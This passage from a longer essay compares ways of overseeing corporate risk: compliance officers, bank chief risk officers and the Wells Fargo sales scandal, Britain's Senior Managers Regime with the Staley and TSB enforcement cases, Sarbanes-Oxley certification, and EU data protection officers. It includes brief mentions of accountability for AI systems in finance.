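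These rewards affect whom companies hire. A prosecutor usually examines a programme only after it has failed to prevent at least one crime, and must judge from the company's records whether it was otherwise sound. The company therefore needs training logs, risk assessments, hotline figures and meeting minutes. It will pay well for someone who can produce them and knows how prosecutors read them, and former prosecutors are obvious candidates. The person it hires may also prevent crimes, but neither the company nor the prosecutor can easily count crimes that never happened, so companies reward the skill of showing that a programme exists more reliably than the skill of making it work.

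### A job anyone may hold

The state created demand for American compliance officers but did not give them the near-monopoly that Freidson described. Much of their working knowledge is of the commission's criteria and the prosecutors' questions, which lawyers and auditors can learn just as well.

Compliance officers can obtain voluntary certification. The best-known American certificate, for Certified Compliance and Ethics Professionals, requires an examination and continuing education. Holders who lose it can go on working, as can a safety adviser whom IOSH has expelled. In *The Emergence of the Australian Compliance Industry*, Parker (1999) expected the success of compliance systems to depend largely on the skills and character of the new profession. By then, the profession had helped to produce a national standard for compliance programmes.

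American regulators protect compliance officers at investment funds, but they haven't done the same for ordinary corporate compliance officers. Since 2004 each fund has had to appoint a chief compliance officer, and its board, including a majority of the independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. The rules also forbid the fund's managers from coercing or misleading the officer.

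### Programmes for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in American employment law. Civil rights laws banned discrimination but left it unclear how employers should comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the proper way to obey the law. In a 2011 study of more than a thousand federal court opinions, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as signs of fair treatment without checking that they worked. If that is right, overseers inside companies helped set the standard by which courts judged their employers.

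Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) extends the criticism to environmental, securities, health care and other law. Krawiec argues that courts and regulators know too little about which compliance structures work, so companies can reduce their liability with cosmetic ones. She finds little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't. She concludes that they may largely be window-dressing. The selection problem weakens this evidence, but the companies and lawyers who defend the discount need evidence that programmes work, and they had little of it.

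Australia's competition regulator had been encouraging companies to adopt compliance programmes since 1991, and sometimes forcing them to. Parker and Nielsen, in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about which parts of a competition and consumer protection programme they had put in place. Most had only a partial system, and businesses that had faced enforcement action tended to have more of the parts. This supports part of the symbolic critique, since many large companies had not built even the visible structures that the regulator wanted. It also suggests that outside pressure leads companies to build more of these structures. But the companies were describing their own systems, and the number of parts in place doesn't show whether they broke the law less often.

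Outside checks may help improve compliance programmes. Parker (2003), in *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits*, studied the audits that Australian regulators required of companies after alleged breaches. Regulators wanted assurance that the programmes worked, but Parker found that the audits were mainly useful as management reviews that prompted improvements.

The critics' own field also has evidence that some structures are more than symbolic. In a 2006 study, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly used three decades of data from 708 American workplaces to compare ways of bringing more women and black men into management. Diversity training did little. Making somebody responsible for progress, such as a dedicated staff member or a committee, produced the broadest gains, and other measures worked better where someone had that responsibility. Researchers can count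 managers by race and sex but not undetected bribes, so compliance officers may find it harder to show that they make a similar difference.

### Chief risk officers and bank losses

Banks are easier to study because those with listed shares publish details of who oversees risk, and their share prices give a daily measure of trouble. The specialist in a bank is the chief risk officer, who monitors risk across the whole organisation. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; final version 2013) covered 72 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

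Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management from six items:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether they are among the five best-paid executives;
- how their pay compares with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance;
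- whether the committee meets more often than average.

They compared the index with tail risk, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Moving up the index by one standard deviation, roughly from the middle of the sample to the top sixth, was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk in their basic model and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself in other years. These reductions would bring the average fall for 1995 to 2010 from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%. During 2007 and 2008, banks that had been one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk, a useful but modest difference.

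Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and strengthened it no more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. To address the selection problem, they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any attitude that stays constant. They also predicted each bank's risk-management index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs after 1998, so that the bank's own choices could not drive the result. The association remained, though they say changing appetites for risk probably explain part of it.

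It is less clear which part of the index matters. When the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight were tested separately, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with better board oversight. Neither was significantly linked to tail risk when each bank was compared with itself over time.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom banks' chief risk officers reported to. They collected data on 372 American banks for 2006, but only about 85, mostly larger ones, disclosed enough to show this. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Having the risk officer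 on the executive board made no clear difference.

This is the closest banking evidence to Hopkins's argument that experts should not answer to the managers they check. But 85 banks is a small sample, and Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid way to rule out other differences between the banks as the explanation. They also found that banks whose boards were more independent did no better in the crisis and sometimes did worse, perhaps because those boards had pressed managers to take profitable risks. Having risk officers report directly to the board may do little good if the board wants to take those risks.

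A later study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), argues that risk officers made matters worse, because banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives soared after many banks had appointed chief risk officers. The sample was the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). The study suggests that the risk officers arrived intending to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and so favoured derivatives that let banks run closer to their limits. Other managers may also have felt safer taking risks once somebody else was in charge of managing them, much as Hale feared line managers would leave safety to the safety officer.

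If Pernell and colleagues are right, the specialists were captured without bullying or threats of dismissal, since they adopted the bank's goals and used their expertise to pursue them. This finding does not directly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's, because holding more derivatives does not necessarily mean suffering larger losses. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so their results for the crisis depend mostly on differences in the officers' rank and pay and in board oversight. A bank can easily appoint a risk officer, and the appointment alone is weak evidence of how much influence the officer will have.

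The best-designed test found no benefit from requiring banks to appoint a chief risk officer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used these thresholds and the timing of the Act to compare banks that had to make changes with banks that did not. It found no sign that either requirement reduced risk. The same Act brought in other rules for banks above $50 billion, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of risk officers, and no banking crisis tested the new posts in those years. Even so, I expect a law that requires only the post to achieve little.

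### Wells Fargo

Before the financial crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score of all 72 banks on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, and it fared better than most during the crisis. Yet between January 2011 and March 2016 it dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales abuses, including opening accounts that customers had not authorised. The index measures senior posts, pay and committees, so a bank can score well even if the risk officers in its business units answer to the people they are meant to check.

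Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm, describes how Carrie Tolstedt ran the retail business, the Community Bank, on steep sales targets. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet the targets. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, a sign that staff were selling accounts people did not want.

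The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary "dotted line" to the central risk department. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, had no power to order changes in a business unit. He could try to persuade the unit, or take a problem to the executive risk committee, the chief executive or the board.

Loughlin saw part of the problem as early as 2012, when a regional leader, Lisa Stevens, told him that the sales goals were unrealistic. He called the Community Bank before the executive risk committee to explain the goals and found its presentation very unsatisfactory. After he spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers, Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to him. Loughlin then suggested to one of Tolstedt's deputies that individual sales goals might be producing poor sales, but he added that he was "just thinking out loud",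 and the goals stayed in place.

That same year, a project team led by the Community Bank's personnel staff reported that the way managers rated employees was creating fear and encouraging bad sales. The project's leader recommended that the bank stop raising sales goals. Tolstedt's team trimmed the goals slightly for 2013, and the project mainly led to more training and monitoring. This is a good example of symbolic compliance, because the bank taught staff not to cheat but kept most of the pressure that led them to do it.

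Loughlin reported sales practices to the board as a significant risk in early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had exposed abuses. That April he learned that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1,000 people for such abuses in 2013 alone. But by December he was telling the chair of the board's risk committee that there was a "good story" to tell, and in February 2015 the risk rating fell from high to medium. He had some grounds for this, because allegations and dismissals had been falling since late 2013. In May 2015 the risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the Community Bank and got a partial figure of 230. The board learned the full total only from the settlements of September 2016.

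The second of the five questions, who appoints and pays the overseer, explains most of this failure. Loughlin's lack of power to stop anything also mattered, but he might not have used such a power, because he was so tentative in 2012 and so reassured by late 2014. Russ Anderson was much closer to the facts. The directors found that she and Tolstedt worked to keep knowledge of problems inside the Community Bank and withheld the dismissal figures from the board. If Loughlin had appointed Russ Anderson and set her pay, the board, which had the power to change the sales goals, might have seen the dismissal figures and the project team's findings in 2012.

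The bank's lawyers are the best evidence against relying on reporting lines alone, because they show that specialists can be independent of a business and still define their job too narrowly to notice what it is doing wrong. They answered to the general counsel rather than to Tolstedt, and they belonged to a licensed profession. By about 2011 some employment lawyers had recognised that sales pressure was a root cause of the cheating. But the legal department concentrated on what dismissed employees might win in court, and in 2013 it found that all such cases over the previous year and a half had settled for less than $1 million in total. Its senior lawyers failed to see the wider danger. Internal auditors mostly found the controls effective and did not look for the cause of the cheating.

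Until the scandal became public, the people who could have changed the sales goals had more to lose by missing them than by ignoring the abuses. In February 2015 Loughlin advised against cutting pay over the sales problem. After the scandal became public, the board dismissed Russ Anderson for cause and cancelled the 2016 bonuses of Loughlin and other senior executives. Tolstedt lost about $66 million in share awards and options.

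The directors had an interest in this account, which places most of the blame on managers and the bank's decentralised structure. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the investigation only nominally independent and noted that a leading shareholder adviser had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. Tolstedt also declined to be interviewed. However, the reporting lines are a matter of record, and the directors admitted that they should have centralised risk management sooner and pressed harder to replace Tolstedt.

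In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk staff from its business units to the central risk department and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Business-unit risk officers now report to the chief risk officer. But the directors concluded that the only sure way to end the abuses was to stop using sales goals to pressure staff. The bank announced in September 2016 that it would abolish product sales goals in its retail branches.

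## Senior managers held personally responsible in finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is the strongest modern form of a generalist duty. Since March 2016, it has required banks to decide in advance which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Wells Fargo, by contrast, penalised its executives only after its sales scandal became public.

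Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### How senior bankers avoided blame

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after regulators found that banks had rigged Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The commission also examined the 2008 crisis and the mis-selling of insurance and other products. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), it concluded that senior bankers had mostly escaped punishment by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

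The ignorance was sometimes deliberate, because executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see. Some did not know that their bank's pay schemes strongly encouraged staff to mis-sell. Executives who could not claim ignorance said that everybody had been party to the decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the novel in which all the suspects turn out to be guilty.

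Regulators already vetted people for senior posts but did not make banks define what each person was responsible for. If a committee of eight executives approved a product that branches later mis-sold, each executive could say that checking it was somebody else's job, and no document would show otherwise. The commission proposed giving every key responsibility to a named person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in committee.

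Bankers had proposed a professional body with its own standards. The commission supported one as a voluntary project but would not rely on it, because banking covers many kinds of work and lacks the common core of learning that most professions have. It thought an effective body might take at least a generation to create, and pointed out that sectors with professional bodies had scandals too.

The commission also criticised the three lines model, which it thought had given banks a false sense of security. It said responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people making money. It therefore also recommended giving the heads of those functions direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence, rather than leaving risk to managers alone.

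### How the regime works

The regulators define a set of senior management functions, including the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. The set also includes the chief risk officer and the heads of compliance and internal audit, so the regime combines managers' duty with specialist oversight. The head of a lending business is responsible for its loans, and the chief risk officer for how well the bank monitors and challenges those loans.

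The regulators then list prescribed responsibilities, such as whistleblowing, outsourcing and the firm's culture, and the firm must assign each one to a senior manager. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they answer for. The firm also draws up a map of how all the responsibilities fit together, which should reveal any gaps.

The firm must next satisfy itself that a candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, then apply to the PRA, the FCA or both for approval. The regulators interview about 5% of candidates. Firms made 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and by then the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate. But firms withdrew 98 applications that year before a decision, and some of those may have been for weak candidates.

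Once in post, the manager must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. To punish a manager under the statutory duty of responsibility, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The commission had wanted managers to have to prove that they had acted reasonably. Parliament enacted this requirement in 2013 but dropped it before it took effect. Conduct rules impose similar obligations directly on each manager, whether or not the firm is also punished.

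Firms must also certify each year that staff below senior manager level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. A firm hiring at either level must obtain references covering the past six years, so that people with bad records cannot simply move to another bank.

The regime borrows much from the professions. Senior managers face an entry test and a code of conduct, and they can be banned from the industry, much as a doctor can be struck off the register. But the state disciplines them, and they share no body of knowledge. Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore have adopted similar regimes, and in 2022 British ministers proposed a "senior responsible individual" for data protection.

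### Reported behaviour and measured results

In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 firms, and 120 replied. Some questions were for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and others were for the staff who ran it. Among the senior managers, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% said it had improved their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues. Among the staff who ran it, 96% saw better behaviour in the industry.

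Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The choice of respondents matters more, because they were judging a regime they were paid to run and were answering the regulator that supervised them. The PRA itself urged some caution for the second reason.

The evaluation also cites a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked bank employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence than the PRA's own survey because the respondents were ordinary employees and the PRA did not run the survey. However, the group surveyed changed over the period, and the figures include no comparison with firms outside the regime.

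The harder figures are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received only 16 such notices about senior managers, out of a population holding about 7,850 senior manager posts.

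None of these figures shows whether banks lost less money, mistreated fewer customers or broke fewer rules because of the regime. The regime applied to banks from 2016, fully to insurers from 2018 and to most other financial firms from 2019, so a researcher could compare firms already covered with firms not yet covered. The PRA's evaluation did not make this comparison.

### The enforcement record

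Regulators have punished very few senior managers under the regime. In an early count, Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* found that the FCA had opened 64 investigations and taken action in one. Between 2022 and October 2024, the FCA took action against senior managers in two cases and closed 28 without any, according to figures obtained by HSF Kramer (2024). The FCA's chair admitted that it had not been selective enough in opening cases. Ashurst reports that the FCA opened seven more investigations between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives.

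The small number of penalties could mean that managers behave well because they fear punishment, or that they have little to fear. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) says regulators accept that the regime has done more as a deterrent than as a source of fines. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, thought it was debatable whether firms' culture had improved, but that clearer responsibilities had sobered many managers. The deterrent may weaken as managers learn how seldom regulators impose penalties.

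#### Jes Staley at Barclays

The first case concerned the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley. In June 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter containing allegations, some of them about Staley, and he tried to find out who wrote it. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he lacked integrity. He kept his job, though Barclays also cut his variable pay for 2016 by £500,000, as the Law Gazette reported.

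According to the Bank of England, the regulators said Staley had a conflict of interest and should have left the compliance department in control of its investigation. Holding him personally liable therefore helped to protect specialists' independence. But Mondaq's *PRA and FCA fine Barclays CEO James Staley over handling of whistleblowing* points out that much the same rule on skill and care had existed since 2005, so the case depended little on the new regime.

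Staley's second case concerned a letter Barclays sent to the FCA in October 2019 about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. Staley approved the letter, which said the two were not close. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) recounts that he had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The letter also misled the regulator about when they had last been in contact. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban Staley from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million because Barclays had already withheld shares due to him, according to The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025).

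Both cases show that a chief executive can be punished, but they were decided on Staley's own conduct. Neither tested whether a senior manager had properly overseen a risk created by other people's work.

#### Carlos Abarca at TSB

The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, did test that. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, was moving from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The supplier was SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, so he was now overseeing his old firm. His statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the move, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services.

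The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what went wrong. TSB had already postponed the move once, partly at Abarca's instigation, and the new plan soon fell behind too. Some services that went live early had problems, but Abarca did not get TSB to reassess formally whether SABIS could handle the rest. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to say it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the assurances it cited from important subcontractors came with caveats and partly described what they expected to do. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically. He said in a single paragraph of the memo recommending that TSB go ahead that the bank could rely on SABIS's confirmation, and the directors never received SABIS's letter.

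TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, all 550 branches were affected, and some problems lasted for months. The regulators fined TSB more than £48 million in 2022. The following April the PRA fined Abarca £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* identifies this as the first penalty for breaking the conduct rules specific to senior managers.

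Here the regime worked much as the commission had intended. Abarca could not claim that someone else was responsible for SABIS, because his statement of responsibilities assigned it to him. The PRA did not have to show that he knew the platform would fail, only that he had relied on an assurance without checking it properly. But the penalty came five years after the failure, and the PRA brought the case under the conduct rules. In March 2026 Latham & Watkins were still waiting for an instructive case on the statutory duty of responsibility.

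### Chief executives who certify the accounts

Staley and Abarca both got into trouble for vouching for a statement they should have checked. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made such vouching a routine duty in the United States. With every quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also certify that they have assessed the company's controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can be jailed for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the offence is wilful.

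The criminal offence depends on what the executive knew, so an executive can claim ignorance as a defence. Richard Scrushy of the health care company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under it. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. Under the British duty, ignorance is a defence only if the manager took reasonable steps to find out.

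In June 2002, just before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, mostly by 14 August, which let researchers measure whether investors valued certification. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no noticeable market reaction to whether companies certified on time. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that bank shares rose on certification, perhaps because banks' assets are hard for outsiders to value and a personal guarantee therefore tells investors more. Share prices show only what investors believed, so neither study shows whether certification made the accounts more reliable.

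*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) is the best-known study of how company accounts changed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies can inflate their reported profits through accounting judgements, such as assuming that more customers will pay their debts, or through real decisions, such as cutting research to meet a target. The study found that the first kind of manipulation fell after 2002 while the second rose. Executives apparently moved to methods that did not require them to certify anything false. The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also changed auditing and internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had made everybody more careful. Still, overseers who ask managers to sign for one measurable result may find that managers achieve it in harmful ways that the signature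 does not cover.

### Scapegoats and technical ignorance

Personal liability may fall on whoever is closest to the failure. At TSB it fell on Abarca, the technology chief, although the board had approved the revised timetable. Before signing for the whole company, chief executives can also ask subordinates to sign for their own areas, as many American companies do with their accounts, and cite those signatures if something goes wrong. Good specialists may avoid the job if they expect to take the blame. In the PRA's survey, a few firms said it was hard to find chief risk officers or heads of operations willing to take on such broad responsibilities, though 83% said the regime had not made it harder to fill senior posts.

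The senior managers regime fixes responsibility before anything goes wrong, when executives can still object to what they are asked to sign. A senior manager who delegates work must choose, instruct and supervise the delegate with reasonable care, so a junior's signature is not a complete defence. This protects junior staff better than it protects specialists. A chief risk officer is also a senior manager, and could face a penalty for failing to challenge a business they had no power to stop. It would be fairer to judge the officer on whether they gave a clear warning and raised it at a high enough level.

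Another objection is that managers cannot take reasonable steps against a danger they do not understand. The parliamentary commission itself blamed the crisis partly on senior managers who put too much faith in mathematical risk models they knew little about, and a duty to take reasonable steps would not have given them that knowledge.

In the TSB case, Abarca was an experienced technologist, but he still relied on a weak assurance. The PRA did not criticise him for missing an obscure coding error. He could have asked whether the tests had finished, what the subcontractors had promised and whether anybody had checked, and so could a manager with no technical training. In the AI launch case, a head of product could ask similar questions about a patch for the failed safeguard. Judging the answers is harder and requires specialists who are free to say that the patch does not work.

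The difficulty grows when an AI system acts on its own. The Mills Review, published in July 2026, examined AI in retail finance for the FCA. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that nobody who responded to the review wanted to change the accountability model, but that the review found it under strain. When an AI system acts within set limits while people monitor it, the responsible manager may be easy to identify but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The review called for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps in such cases.

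### Paperwork and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Firms complain most often about defensive paperwork. Managers who may have to prove years later that they acted reasonably have a strong incentive to record each meeting, add another approval and avoid unusual decisions. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, and some blamed uncertainty about what they had to document.

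Parliament wanted some of that caution, since bankers had taken too many risks with other people's money. Records can also be useful, for example when a departing manager leaves a successor a written account of unresolved problems, and 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers. The TSB case suggests that a signed assurance will not protect a manager who failed to question it. But with so few cases to learn from, a nervous manager cannot easily tell how much checking is enough, and will probably keep more records than anyone needs.

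The government took up the complaint in July 2025, when the Treasury and both regulators consulted on reforms. They want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). In April 2026 the regulators published a first set of changes, mostly adjustments to the rules on criminal record checks, temporary appointments, references and updating documents. Most took effect that month, and others followed in July.

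Larger changes depend on a bill that ministers introduced in the House of Lords in May 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons, it would let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments without waiting for approval. It would also remove from statute the annual certification of other staff and the requirement for statements of responsibilities, and let the regulators decide how much of each to keep in their own rules. The bill was still before the Lords in July, and the regulators were expected to consult on those rules later in the year.

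Dropping pre-approval for some posts would probably do little harm, because the PRA has rarely turned anybody down. The statements of responsibilities matter much more. Without Abarca's statement, the PRA would have had to argue about who was responsible for SABIS before it could ask whether he had done the job properly.

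## Data protection officers

European Union law protects a data protection officer from their employer but gives the officer no power over the employer's decisions. If the organisation breaks data protection law, regulators fine the organisation, not the officer. At a British bank, by contrast, regulators can fine a senior manager for failures in that manager's part of the business.

### From German law to European law

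West Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 1977 required a company to appoint an officer if it regularly had at least five employees processing personal data by computer. The officer had to be expert and reliable, and reported directly to the owner or the board. Nobody could instruct the officer on how to apply that expertise or penalise them for doing the job. Lawmakers had given company safety specialists almost the same protections four years earlier. They later raised the threshold for appointing a data protection officer to ten employees and, in November 2019, to 20.

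Germany's states also have data protection authorities, public regulators that inspect companies. A company's data protection officer is its employee or contractor and has no public powers.

A 1995 European directive let countries excuse companies that appointed an independent officer from notifying a regulator of their data processing. Many countries did not require such an officer until the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, took effect in May 2018.

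Article 37 of the GDPR requires public authorities, except courts doing judicial work, to have a data protection officer. Other organisations need one if their core activities involve regularly and systematically monitoring people on a large scale, as when an advertising company tracks phone users. They also need one if their core activities involve processing sensitive data on a large scale, as a hospital does with health records. Several companies in a group can share an officer, and the officer can be an outside contractor.

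Article 39 lists the officer's tasks. The officer advises the organisation and its staff on their legal obligations and monitors whether they comply, including through training and audits. When the organisation assesses the impact of a risky use of data, the officer advises if asked and monitors the assessment. The officer also cooperates with the regulator and acts as its contact point.

Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in everything that concerns personal data, and to provide the necessary resources and access. The organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for carrying them out. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

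The officer can advise and escalate but cannot stop anything. However, Article 39 lets the officer consult the regulator on any matter where appropriate, and the regulator can order an organisation to stop using data unlawfully. This gives the officer a way to challenge management's decisions from outside the organisation, although an officer who is an employee will still have to work with the same managers afterwards.

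The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but no licence. The organisation gives the regulator the officer's contact details, but the regulator does not test the officer before the appointment. Officers can earn voluntary certificates, such as those of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

### Which other jobs an officer can hold

The GDPR lets officers hold other jobs as long as these don't create a conflict of interest. The best-known early test involved Proximus, Belgium's largest telecoms operator, whose data protection officer was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. The Belgian data protection authority (APD) found this while investigating a data breach that Proximus had reported. It fined the company €50,000 over the conflict but imposed no penalty for the breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dilemma of the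 Part-Time DPO* (2020).

Proximus argued that audit, risk and compliance only advise the rest of the company, so their director made no decisions about how it used personal data. APD's *Décision quant au fond n° 18/2020* (2020) rejected this because even an advisory department uses personal data, and the person who runs it decides why and how. If that person were also the data protection officer, they would have to check their own decisions. The authority also saw a tension between the officer's position of trust and internal audits that could lead to an employee's dismissal.

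The APD's inspectors also complained that Proximus told its data protection officer the outcome of risk assessments without consulting the officer. Proximus replied that informing the officer was enough. The APD said that only informing an officer after a decision would leave the role without substance, but it accepted that in practice this officer had analysed the risks and given advice beforehand. It therefore found no breach on this point, and added that the officer advises on the final decision but does not share responsibility for it.

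The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set a general test three years later in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), which concerned an officer who also chaired his company's elected works council. The company had removed him as officer in 2017 at the request of the Thuringian state data protection authority, and he sued to keep the post. The court held that officers cannot have other duties that lead them to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data". National courts must judge each case on its facts, including the organisation's structure.

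In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld the removal, because a works council decides what personal data to request from the employer and how to use it. As data protection officer, the council's chair would have been checking decisions he had helped to make. This conflict had nothing to do with loyalty to the company, since the chair of a works council is hardly under management's control.

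This rule protects the officer's judgement but limits their influence. The people who could most easily change how a company uses data, such as its head of marketing or technology, are the most likely to be barred from the post. The company must therefore choose someone with less power and make sure its more powerful staff listen to them.

### How far the protection from dismissal goes

The GDPR forbids an employer to dismiss an officer for doing the job, but employers seldom give that as their reason. German law therefore goes further by allowing a company that is legally required to have an officer to dismiss that person only for a cause serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice. Their employment remains protected for a year after they stop being the officer.

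The German company Leistritz challenged that rule. It had appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer in February 2018. That July it gave her notice, saying it was outsourcing both jobs in a reorganisation. German courts found the dismissal invalid because a reorganisation was not a serious enough cause, and the company appealed.

In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU allowed Germany to keep its stricter rule. The court said that the GDPR protects an officer's independence but does not govern the whole employment relationship, so countries may add protections. Those protections must not stop an employer from removing an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly. In *X-FAB*, the court later extended this limit to officers with a conflict of interest. According to Bird & Bird, Germany's Federal Labour Court followed the *Leistritz* ruling.

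An officer is much easier to remove in a country without such a rule. An employer there can abolish the post in a genuine reorganisation, and an officer who suspects a pretext has to prove it. The German rule largely removes that problem but makes an appointment hard to reverse. Some German legal scholars objected that this put economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for the long term. A company can avoid part of that burden by hiring a contractor and letting the contract run out, which leaves the officer with little of the security the rule was meant to provide.

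### What organisations told their regulators

By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations in Europe had registered a data protection officer, according to IAPP research. That year 25 data protection authorities examined how the role was working. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 responses (about 28%), 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers.

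One authority handled 10 replies and another 10,257. The EDPB mostly reported the mean or median of the national percentages, so a country with few replies counts as much as one with thousands. The figures are therefore a rough guide to differences across Europe and do not show the share of all European organisations that follow the rules.

#### Missing officers and stretched ones

Only 12 respondents admitted they had no officer when the law required one. Some said they hired outside help when they thought it necessary, or that their officer had left and they could not find another. The EDPB thought it highly unlikely that 12 was close to the true number. Few organisations would volunteer such a breach to a regulator, and six authorities sent the questionnaire to officers already registered with them, which would miss organisations without one.

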